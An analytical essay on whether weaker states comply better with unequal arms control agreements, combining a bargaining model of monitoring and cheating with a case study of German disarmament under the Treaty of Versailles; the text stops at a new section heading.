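# Do Weaker States Comply Better with Unequal Arms Agreements?

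## The claim that weaker states comply better, and how to test it

Arms control agreements are commitments by rival or potentially rival states to limit their weapons, their forces or where they keep them. The political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 of them since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement*. Some are between evenly matched rivals, while in others the winner of a war dictates terms to the loser. In 1919 the victors of the First World War forbade Germany to own tanks but kept their own, and Germany faced invasion if it refused the terms. Japan, which had been on the winning side, signed a treaty in 1922 that let it keep three tons of battleship for every five that the United States kept. It had sent a delegation to bargain and got something in return.

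One view is that weak states comply better than strong ones with unequal arms agreements because they cannot win an arms race and have reason to fear punishment. The opposite view is that weakness makes compliance harder, because a weak state resents the limits, has more to gain from secretly building a weapon that would cancel its enemy's lead, or is afraid to let inspectors in. Each view fits some well-known case, so citing individual cases does little to settle the question.

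### Unequal in what?

Writers on unequal arms agreements often fail to distinguish inequality in power, in permitted arms and in the ability to enforce. Inequality in power is a difference in the parties' military and economic strength, whatever the agreement allows each of them. Inequality in permitted arms depends only on the agreement's text. The ability to enforce is the ability to detect that the other side has broken a limit and then punish it. An unequal agreement is one in which one side is much stronger, may keep more arms, or both, so it helps to specify which is meant each time.

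Inequalities in a treaty's terms, in the parties' power, and in their ability to enforce the treaty don't always occur together. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids the same weapons to the United States and to Iceland, which has no army, so its terms are equal despite a very large gap in power. The ability to enforce depends partly on power, but also on distance, allies, what voters will tolerate, and legal position. For example, a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto measures against itself. Germany in 1919 was at a disadvantage in all three respects. Japan in 1922 had the smaller economy and the smaller naval quota, but the United States had also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan harder to punish in its own waters. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses this exchange to show how adversaries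 can each gain a different advantage from one treaty.

It also matters how the weaker side came to sign, because a state that bargained for its limits has at least had the chance to refuse those it found unacceptable. An agreement is imposed if a state accepts it under defeat, occupation or the threat of force, and negotiated otherwise. The line is sometimes blurred. Maurer himself writes of the "imposition" of the battleship ratio on Japan, and Iran bargained over its nuclear programme in 2015 under heavy economic sanctions, which are pressure but not force.

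### The claim, premise by premise

The argument that weaker states comply better is that a much weaker state would lose an arms race, so a limit on arms takes little from it that it could otherwise have had. *Arms races and arms control* (Kydd 2000) offers some theoretical support. In its model, arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and it is uncertain whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. If it is already clear which state would run out of money first, the two have less reason to race. But the argument works best for weapons whose value depends on numbers, such as battleships or tank divisions, because a state that could never match its rival's fleet may still be able to afford one weapon that makes the fleet matter much less.

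The next premise is that weak states fear punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, discuss a remark by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two scholars of treaty law, that sanctions usually succeed better against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries. Chayes and Chayes meant this as a criticism, arguing that if only major powers can impose sanctions alone, the legitimacy of sanctions as a way of enforcing treaties is deeply suspect. Their observation supports the premise, but it also suggests why a weak state might come to hate the agreement.

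These two premises suggest that the weak state will sign, and that part of the claim is fairly secure. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that states can want arms control without being roughly equal, contrary to a common belief. A stronger state can use an agreement to preserve its advantage, and the weaker one may dislike the terms but still prefer them to the alternative. Germany disarmed in exchange for remaining a sovereign country, and Iran accepted limits in exchange for an end to sanctions. Agreements that leave the stronger side ahead are also common. A chapter of Lippert's *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), written with Jordan Becker, examines 29 European agreements on non-nuclear arms between 1919 and 2015. The military balance stayed the same in 22 of them. The stronger side gave up some of its lead in the other seven,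 reaching parity in three, but the weaker side never ended up stronger.

None of this yet shows that the weak state keeps its word, which is the last and disputed step in the argument. A state signs because of the threats and rewards it faces at the time. To keep complying, it must expect the threat to last, the reward to arrive, and no easier way out to appear. If the claim is right, the weaker party should commit few violations, mostly minor ones, let inspectors in, and become less careful about complying as the power gap closes.

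### Three objections and what each predicts

The oldest objection is that weaker states resent unequal terms. A state may sign an agreement but regard its terms as illegitimate from the first day, and so comply only as far as it is forced to. We would then expect it to violate the agreement wherever enforcement slackens, even clauses with little military value, and its politicians to win support by attacking the treaty. We would expect open exit, meaning that the state publicly leaves or renounces the agreement, as soon as it judges this safe. Imposed agreements should also do worse than negotiated ones that demand as much. There is some support for this objection in general surveys. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe*, notes that defeated states tend to defect when they believe they can overturn the conditions of defeat, and cites Fred Tanner's 1993 judgement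 that the chances of a lasting arms agreement after a lopsided war are close to nil. Lippert doubts that Tanner looked at enough cases to support that judgement, which seems fair.

Covert breakout is a different worry, in which a state secretly builds what the agreement forbids and hopes to finish before anyone catches it. This appeals to a weak state when the forbidden weapon is an equalising weapon, one that would cancel most of the stronger side's advantage. Cheating might make a weak state safe from attack, whereas a strong state would gain only a marginal advantage. The state need not have a grievance, and we would expect cheating to cluster on the few weapons that could change the balance and in the places where monitoring is poorest. (Monitoring covers any means of seeing whether a party complies, from spies and satellites to inspectors whom it admits by consent.) The state might meanwhile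 keep every visible limit, so its record would look excellent until somebody discovered the secret work. Judgements of compliance made at the time may therefore need correcting once the archives open.

The remaining objection concerns preventive attack, a strike to stop a rival growing stronger. Inspections that prove compliance can also reveal what an enemy needs to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A weaker state can safely reveal less. If this danger drives behaviour, even a state that has disarmed will obstruct inspectors. It will guard its leaders' whereabouts and its air defences more closely than its old weapons plants, and it will cooperate less whenever its enemy talks of overthrowing the government. A weaker state also needs assurance, a believable promise that it will not be punished if it complies,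 because fear of punishment gives it a reason to comply only if compliance brings safety.

A state may turn inspectors away because it is secretly building banned weapons or because it fears a preventive attack. Outsiders can distinguish the two only from later evidence of what was at the site, but governments have to decide how to respond before then. For the same reason, any count of violations that treats a blocked inspection as proof of hidden arms should be read with caution.

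### Compliance can mean very little

Compliance means keeping to the agreed limits. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes it from effectiveness, which is how far a rule changes behaviour in the way its makers wanted. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, though the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures, and the quotas saved few whales. Similarly, many of the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars from building nuclear weapons were not building them anyway.

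Raustiala notes that when the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, pollution fell with output, and the successor states were in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without having done anything to comply. A poor state may likewise keep to an arms limit because it could not have paid for the forbidden weapons. This counts as compliance and fits the idea that weak states comply better, but it isn't evidence that they fear punishment, and it may end when the state's income rises. Conversely, a state that builds slightly above its limit, when it would otherwise have built three times as much, has broken an agreement that changed its behaviour a good deal.

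How long an agreement lasts is a separate question from whether states comply with it. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, as Egel and Vaynman recount, but the treaty stayed in force. It ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, as its terms allowed.

### The selection effect

The general form of this difficulty is the selection effect, in which compliance looks high because states mostly sign what they already meant to do. Downs and colleagues raised this objection against scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and who had concluded that punishment hardly matters. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in rehearsal time have hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no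 cuts, hears about equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not checked whether the orchestras with less practice switched to easier pieces, as they may have done.

The treaty equivalent of a difficult piece is what they call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their formal example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. The punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. For an arms agreement, this means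 that a weak state's compliance depends on both its vulnerability to punishment and what the forbidden weapon would be worth to it.

The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues present also supports their argument. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction, and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Keeping such a promise takes little effort. The Washington naval treaty, which they describe as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most trouble with compliance. The argument has weaknesses, which they largely admit. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so depth is always an estimate, and the deep American–Soviet cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s included little provision for punishment. They answer that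 Soviet politics had changed so much by then that the old arms programme was no longer the right baseline. That may well be true, but a similar answer could protect the theory from almost any counterexample.

Egel and Vaynman treat the idea that states sign only what they plan to do anyway as part of the "common wisdom" they want to correct, and they point to the long record of cheating. That record shows that selection is incomplete, but not that the average treaty required much. Downs and colleagues expected violations too, and more of them in the demanding treaties.

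Selection affects negotiated and imposed agreements differently. A weak state that negotiates can hold out for limits it would have kept anyway, so its compliance proves little. Germany did not choose its limits in 1919, so any compliance it showed is harder to attribute to selection. Imposed agreements are therefore a better test of whether power can make a state act against its wishes. But they should also cause the most resentment, and results from them may not apply to agreements that both sides bargained for. Strong states also tend to demand the strictest terms and most intrusive inspections from states they already suspect, which would make the weaker parties to unequal agreements look less compliant than weak states in general.

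### Three comparisons

No single comparison solves all of these problems, but three of them have different flaws. One follows the same state under the same agreement as the power gap changes. Germany rebuilt its strength during the 1920s and 1930s while the text of the 1919 treaty stayed largely the same. If weakness had been keeping Germany compliant, its violations should have grown as it recovered. If it cheated just as much at its weakest, fear was not restraining it. But governments also change over fifteen years, and a new government may want different things.

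Comparing the weaker and stronger parties to the same treaty removes that problem, since both are bound by the same rules in the same years. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 suit this comparison because they limited Japan and Italy alongside Britain and the United States. If the claim is right, the weaker navies should have broken fewer limits, and by smaller amounts. However, the comparison cannot control for how much the limits constrained each state. If a parliament is unwilling to fund a fleet as large as the treaty allows, the state will seem to be complying willingly even though the limit doesn't constrain it.

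Another test is to compare unequal agreements with equal ones and see which kind states kept. In a 2024 article, Lippert found that among 22 European agreements, those that put numerical limits on rival great powers were more likely to fail. This could support the claim, because great-power rivals are closer to equal than a victor and a defeated country are. But such rivals also compete in more places, have more money to get round a limit, and are harder for anyone else to punish. Any of these differences could explain the failures, and equality of power may have little to do with it. The comparison is therefore good evidence only where the agreements are similar in other respects, above all in how far they required the parties to depart from what they would have done anyway.

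## Why a power gap can help or hurt compliance

Weakness can make a state more fearful, and it also affects how much the state would gain from the forbidden weapon. The claim that weaker states comply better rests on the fear, but a bargaining model by Coe and Vaynman accounts for both effects. They built it to explain why arms agreements are rare, and it does not require the state that might arm to be the weaker one. Making that state weaker in the model shows how a wider power gap changes the temptation to cheat.

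### A state that might arm and a state that watches

A weak state, which might build a new weapon, and a strong state, which watches it, are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in every round of the game. In each round the strong state either offers a division or acts to protect its lead, through an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or a military build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions as equivalent because they are all costly and all meant to preserve the balance of power.

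If the weak state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on the weapon. If the attempt fails, the state can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, and the strong state has to offer better terms from then on because fighting a newly armed rival is less attractive.

Without an agreement, the weak state tries to arm whenever the expected gain justifies the cost, and the strong state either fights or tolerates it. Both outcomes waste resources that an agreement could save. Under an agreement, the weak state promises not to arm, and in return the strong state gives it better terms than its weakness alone would earn. If the strong state detects an attempt to arm, or the weapon appears, the agreement ends and both sides behave as they would have without one. As punishment, the weak state loses the better terms and may also face war.

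Suppose that the strong state monitors only by its own means, such as spies and satellites. The weak state will then keep the agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one round's secret attempt produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the strong state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
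- S is the waste that the agreement saves, and so the most that the strong state would pay as a reward for compliance.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- Wn is what the weak state can expect once it is newly armed.
- Vp is what it can expect after the strong state has caught and punished it.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is how much better it is to have the weapon than to be punished, multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. A cheat loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes visible, or if the attempt fails and the strong state notices. The inequality comes from comparing the payoffs of complying and cheating. A compliant state can expect at most Vp + S. A cheat spends k, then gets Wn if it succeeds, Vp if it fails and the strong state catches it, and Vp + S if it fails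 unnoticed.

### What a wider gap does to the temptation

The numbers in this example do not describe any real pair of states. δ is 0.9, which makes the disputed good worth 10 over all rounds. An attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five, and the agreement saves 1. The weak state can expect 2.5 of the 10 after punishment and 6.5 if it gets the weapon. The temptation to cheat is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.62, and the expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ. The agreement holds only if the strong state would detect at least about 61 per cent of failed attempts.

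If the power gap widens so that the weak state can expect only 1.5 after punishment, while the weapon would still bring it 6.5, the temptation rises to 0.80 and the required detection rate to about 86 per cent.

A weaker state needs closer watching, even though it has more to fear from a conflict, because it also gets less out of complying. The best terms that the strong state would offer fall from 3.5 to 2.5, while Vp falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so the weak state still loses exactly 1 if it is caught. But the gap between its present position and the one that the weapon would give it has grown.

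This depends on the weapon keeping its value as the gap widens, as an equalising weapon does. A few nuclear warheads might keep their value, but extra tanks probably would not. If the weak state's value once armed also drops by 1, to 5.5, the required detection rate returns to 61 per cent, so the wider gap makes no difference.

A weapon that adds little can make monitoring unnecessary. Suppose it would raise the weak state only from 1.5 to 2.3. The strong state would not fight to prevent that, so an agreement saves only the cost of arming, about 0.36. The temptation to cheat is then 0.044. The expected loss from cheating is larger, at 0.064, even if the strong state never detects a failed attempt, because a successful one would still end the agreement.

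| Illustrative case | After punishment (Vp) | Once armed (Wn) | Waste saved (S) | Chance of success (λ) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gap | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 61% |
| Wide gap, equalising weapon | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Wide gap, weapon loses value too | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 61% |
| Wide gap, weapon adds little | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.2 | none |
| Wide gap, equalising weapon, slower programme | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 32% |

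The last row shows one way strength can help. A powerful state may be able to slow the weapons programme by blocking imports or by sabotage. Halving the programme's chance of success in each round cuts the required detection rate from 86 to 32 per cent, which more than undoes the effect of the wider gap. A powerful state can usually afford better intelligence too, so it may reach a high detection rate that a poorer rival could not. How a state uses its strength seems to matter more than the size of the gap.

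Coe and Vaynman draw similar lessons about particular weapons. A state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner, because its secret programme would succeed sooner. An agreement that allows such a state a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden warheads matter less when it already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because they are large and do not look like civilian goods.

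### Inspections that make an attack easier

If the strong state's own intelligence is not good enough, the weak state can admit inspectors. The same condition then applies with a higher detection rate. If inspections revealed nothing except arming, Coe and Vaynman show, the two states could always find a level of inspection that worked, however tempting the weapon. Because of the transparency–security trade-off, however, an agreement with inspectors has to meet a further condition:

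1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWn + (1−λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here WoA is the strong state's expected payoff from a conflict with a weak state that has opened itself to inspection. Vc is the weak state's expected payoff if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The left-hand side adds this round's value to what each side could get by leaving the agreement. The strong state would leave by attacking while its opponent is exposed, and the weak state by withdrawing openly and racing to build the weapon. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed good, which is 10 in the example. If the left-hand side exceeds 10, no division of the good can keep both sides in the agreement.

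In the wide-gap example with the equalising weapon, the strong state can expect 7.5 from fighting an opponent that has never admitted inspectors. If inspections don't improve its prospects, the left-hand side is 9.9 and the agreement survives. If inspections raise them to 8, the left-hand side is 10.35 and the agreement fails because attack has become too attractive. The limit is about 7.61, so inspections can improve the strong state's prospects by only about 0.11. With the moderate gap, where the strong state starts from 6.5, they can improve them by about 0.31. With an equalising weapon, a wider gap therefore requires closer inspection and also makes inspection more dangerous to accept.

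How severe the trade-off is depends on what the agreement limits and what kind of state is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Production happens slowly in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Assembly is quick and could happen at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more. Admitting inspectors reveals little about a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants, but a great deal about a government that hides the condition of its army and economy and relies on the army to stay in power. Weakness alone doesn't create these problems, but a closed government facing a much stronger enemy has the most to lose from each disclosure.

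Coe and Vaynman prove in their appendix that, without an agreement, the weak state in the model stays closed even though everybody knows it is trying to arm. Its intentions are no secret, so it keeps inspectors out only to avoid weakening itself in a conflict. This is a further reason not to count a blocked inspection as proof of hidden arms.

### Attacks on suspicion and promises that nobody believes

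In Coe and Vaynman's model, the strong state may miss cheating but never detects cheating that did not happen, so it never punishes a compliant state by mistake. Real intelligence services do raise false alarms. Including them in the model would weaken the weak state's incentive to comply, because it would risk punishment even if it complied.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows how suspicion can lead to war when a state could gain power by investing in arms. If its rival could see every investment, the threat of a preventive attack would deter the state, and peace would hold. If the state can hide the investment, it has reason to finish the weapon secretly and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Coe and Vaynman add that uncertainty alone does not produce war, since a suspected state could allow inspections. War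 becomes a danger when inspections would also help the attacker.

A strong state that wants compliance must make both its threats and its restraint believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but its restraint less so. A state that expects to win a war with few losses is more likely to carry out a threat, but also more likely to make another demand after the first succeeds. A much weaker state may then decide that it will suffer either way and refuse to concede anything.

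The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, calls this the assurance dilemma and uses it to reinterpret Iraq's disarmament. Pauly argues that Iraqi leaders found the threats against them credible throughout, and mostly defied the threats when they expected punishment whether or not they complied. Pauly also describes a trap for a state that has cheated and wants to stop. To prove that it has disarmed, it must admit what it used to have, and the admission may bring new punishment. Confessing only what the other side already knows then seems safest, but it makes every later discovery look like proof of bad faith.

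### Why strong states' threats so often fail

Fear of a stronger state does not appear to produce compliance reliably. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it did not get it. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4 per cent). Challengers that outspent their targets on their armed forces succeeded in 36.2 per cent of cases, compared with 59.6 per cent for other challengers. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases against opponents without nuclear weapons.

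Sechser stresses that these are raw comparisons, and the cases are not a random sample. A state with no military advantage probably makes a threat only when it has special reason to expect success, while a strong state can risk a threat that may fail. The data also exclude demands that a weak state meets before anyone threatens force. Giving up territory once is also different from keeping an arms limit for twenty years. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that weak states do what stronger states demand.

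Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains the pattern by reputation. A weak state that gives in once may invite further demands, so it stands to lose more than what it hands over. The challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that stronger challengers are more likely to underestimate the loss and offer too little. The Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939 illustrate the argument. They included a naval base, islands and a revision of the border near Leningrad. Finland refused and fought. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first asked for. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds that demands also fail because a stronger state has less to fear from a war and so makes larger and riskier ones.

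This suggests that a strong state may ask for too much in an arms agreement. It may misjudge the burden on the weaker state, or think that burden doesn't matter, and so impose limits that the weaker state has strong reason to evade.

In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) identifies a weak point in the reputation argument. In Sechser's model, the weaker state thinks another confrontation is more likely than the stronger state does, and this disagreement grows with the power gap. Debs sees no clear reason why it should grow. Standard theories of reputation, if anything, imply that the stronger state should worry more about its reputation, because it has more commitments to protect. In Debs's own model, a weak state that expects the strong one to raise its demands later asks for better terms at the start. Distrust then means the strong state must concede more to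 reach a bargain, but it doesn't make war more likely. Debs still finds that a large power gap can lead to war, but this is because the strong state hopes to crush its opponent in the first battle and never have to make concessions again.

That is a good objection where the weak state can bargain. A government that doubts the other side's promises can ask for sanctions relief in advance, or for limits that it could reverse quickly. The objection is less persuasive for imposed agreements. A weak state that distrusts the other side cannot improve the terms, so we should expect it to evade them later.

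### Strength also makes punishment believable

This doesn't mean that a strong state would get better compliance by being weaker. In the wide-gap example with the equalising weapon, if war were much more damaging to the strong state, so that it could expect only 5.5 from fighting instead of 7.5, it would rather tolerate the weapon than fight over it. Knowing this, the weak state could expect about 3.8 without an agreement, up from 1.5. Even certain detection would then not make the weak state comply, because the strong state would do so little in response. The result is this stark partly because the rounds in the example are long, so one attempt in five succeeds before anyone can react. Faster detection would make an agreement possible again, but a state needs much better monitoring if it is unwilling to fight.

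The survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues also favours strength, though it tests opinions, not government behaviour. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. Respondents read different versions of the scenario, which varied whether China or the United States had the military advantage in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

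When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and its promise of restraint less believable, by about 0.2 points. The effect on the threat outweighed the effect on the promise, and respondents became less willing to resist. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat.

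The typical respondent began by thinking China was as likely as not to act on its threat, so extra power had plenty of room to make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already highly credible, more power may add little to it and still damage the assurance. That situation is closer to a small state facing a superpower than to Americans thinking about China. They give no threshold, but in my reading a power gap probably helps compliance most while the weak state still doubts that cheating would be punished. Once it expects punishment, a record of leaving compliant states alone is likely to achieve more than additional force.

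### Status and humiliation

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states care about what they can win and what it costs. The model leaves out the possibility that a government or its public finds the terms insulting. Sechser's article on threats cites the political scientist Robert Art, who thinks demands to give something up are harder to enforce than warnings not to act, partly because such demands humiliate the target.

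In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Steven Ward argues that when people in a state that wants recognition as an equal conclude that others will never grant it, politicians who want to reject the international order altogether gain ground over those who want to work within it. An unequal quota can encourage that conclusion even if it leaves the country safe. Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that states which have suffered a humiliating defeat become more likely to use force later, often against weaker third parties, to show that they still count.

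Part of this would fit into the model. If the humiliation of living under the terms cancelled a fifth of what the agreement saves, the required detection rate in the moderate-gap example would rise from 61 to about 83 per cent, with no change in the weapon or the military balance. Other parts fit badly. In the model, a state has little reason to break a limit of minor military value, or to do so in public, but a humiliated state may want to because the defiance restores its standing. Better monitoring would not deter that. Counting violations would also miss the harm if, as Barnhart's argument implies, a state kept its arms limits but took out its resentment on a weaker neighbour.

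## Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, 1919–1936

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919 under threat of invasion, so the selection effect explains little of any later compliance. The terms were also humiliating, so Germany is a good case for studying whether resentment leads a weak state to break its arms limits.

The disarmament terms, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919), limited the army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and allowed it only to keep order at home and guard the frontiers. Ordinary soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five. No more than 5 per cent of either group could leave early in any year, which stopped Germany from building up a trained reserve by giving large numbers of young men short periods of service. Germany had to abolish conscription and dissolve the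 Great General Staff, the officers who had planned its wars. It could not make or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas, prepare for mobilisation, or send military missions abroad.

The treaty also barred Germany from having an air force. The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* lists a remaining fleet of six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, with 15,000 men and no submarines. Other clauses barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and let the Allies occupy much of it in zones that they would leave at five-year intervals.

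These numbers came out of a bargain among the victors. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, finds that disarming Germany had not been an Allied war aim. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had campaigned on ending conscription at home and wanted a German army of volunteers. France preferred German conscripts because it feared that a ban on conscription would set a precedent for its own army, and it accepted a volunteer force only in return for a smaller one. The proposed ceiling fell from 400,000 men to 200,000, then 140,000, then 100,000. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, also wanted to control German military spending. The final treaty did not include this, and Germany later spent heavily on weapons research.

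### The inspectors and their limits

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air force, supervised the disarmament. They could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. The Germans had to destroy the surplus weapons while the inspectors watched, and pay for the whole operation. The figures in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* put the commissions' upkeep at about 29 million gold marks. Tanner's figure is over 38 million.

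The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, based in Berlin under the French general Charles Nollet, was the largest of the three. According to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a history written for the US government's arms control agency, Nollet counted 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men on its staff. Tanner reports 33,381 inspections over thirty-nine and a half months, or about 28 a day. General Morgan, a British member of the commission, still thought the staff far too small for the job.

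The Allies had meant to finish disarming Germany by 31 March 1920, but the treaty came into force only that January, mainly because they were waiting to see whether the United States would join. Nobody had counted Germany's weapons in the meantime. Hundreds of thousands had passed into civilian hands, and the Germans said they had already destroyed others. The inspectors never had a reliable starting figure, so they could never say with confidence how many weapons were missing.

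The treaty's wording caused further trouble. Germany had to surrender its "war material", which the treaty did not define. Morgan asked whether the term covered a field kitchen or a lorry, and the armaments section found that factories made sporting and military rifles on practically the same machines. The commissions also had authority only over clauses with a deadline, about half of the total. The bans on making tanks, preparing for mobilisation and training civilians in clubs had no deadline, and it was unclear who should supervise them.

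German obstruction was mostly petty. Inspectors had to travel with German liaison officers, who sometimes failed to appear, giving the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the naval commission reported that the destruction of weapons had almost stopped. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, though General Francis Bingham, who led the armaments section, called these attacks exceptions. Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns at one plant in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they exposed, with money the German government had to advance.

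When inspectors found a violation, they could only report it. Their reports went to a military committee under Foch, then to a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris. Only the heads of government could decide on major measures. France held four of the nine votes on the military commission's council until 1923, when the ambassadors replaced majority voting with unanimity. This gave Britain a veto, and the commission's work slowed.

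### What Germany gave up and what it hid

By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to *New York Times* figures that Tanner quotes. It had also cut its army to 100,000 men. Germany disarmed this far when it was at its weakest and had occupying troops on its soil.

Threats seem to have sped up German disarmament. At the Spa conference in Belgium in July 1920, General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army, asked for fifteen months to cut it to 100,000 men. The Allies gave him until 1 January 1921, and by 30 December Foch's committee reported that Germany had done so. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless it met their demands on arms and reparations (payments for war damage). Germany accepted, and by the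 autumn it had carried out most of the disarmament terms.

The last general inspection ran from September 1924 to January 1925 and involved more than 2,000 visits. Tanner reports that it found Germany in compliance with 95 per cent of the terms, but that percentage gives minor clauses the same weight as vital ones. Germany's violations included a revived General Staff, short-term recruits in the army, a police force with a military character, and arms factories not converted to civilian work. The Allies judged that together these would let Germany rebuild a mass army.

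Seeckt had divided the General Staff's duties among several offices, which made the staff hard to detect. He trained his 100,000 men as the core of a larger force. In September 1922 he wrote that the German government must have no official knowledge of the army's talks with the Soviet Union. But Burns and Urquidi note that leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s knew at least the outline of the secret work, and some supported it.

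The German army lent weapons and officers to irregular units fighting Polish insurgents in Upper Silesia in 1921, though Burns and Urquidi doubt that it gave the paramilitary groups much secret help outside emergencies. A memorandum from the arms manufacturer Krupp, discovered after 1945, describes a January 1922 agreement with the army ministry to evade the treaty together. The navy subsidised a design office in The Hague to keep up its knowledge of submarines.

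Some of the evasion was legal. The treaty limited the displacement of new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns. German engineers saved weight with electrically welded hulls and other techniques, and produced "pocket battleships" with striking power comparable to a full-sized battleship's. Burns and Urquidi think weapons work by private German firms in other countries may also have been legal.

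Germany's most serious breach was its military cooperation with the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. The Soviet Union wanted military technology, and the German army wanted somewhere to test forbidden weapons and train men to use them. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes on Soviet soil. German pilots later trained at Lipetsk, and tank crews at a school near Kazan that the Germans called Kama. The two armies also worked together on poison gas. The Allies had early indications of this but no hard evidence. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published details that German Social Democrats had leaked, and the Soviet government confirmed them. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors.

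British and French officials thought that close supervision had worked. Coe and Vaynman cite French officials who admitted this in 1921–22, and British officials who worried in 1925 about whether they could still observe German compliance as supervision wound down. These views are good evidence about visible things in Germany, such as guns, barracks and factories. Burns and Urquidi go further, concluding from captured German documents that no important evasion from 1923 to 1927 escaped the inspectors. That seems too generous, given how little the inspectors could prove about the Soviet work. Burns and Urquidi themselves warn that people who violate treaties may not document their violations.

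The pattern fits covert breakout, since Germany moved its cheating to places with poor monitoring and to weapons it lacked altogether. But the programme was too small to cancel the Allies' advantage, and it mainly gave Germany knowledge it could use later.

### Punishing a disarmed state

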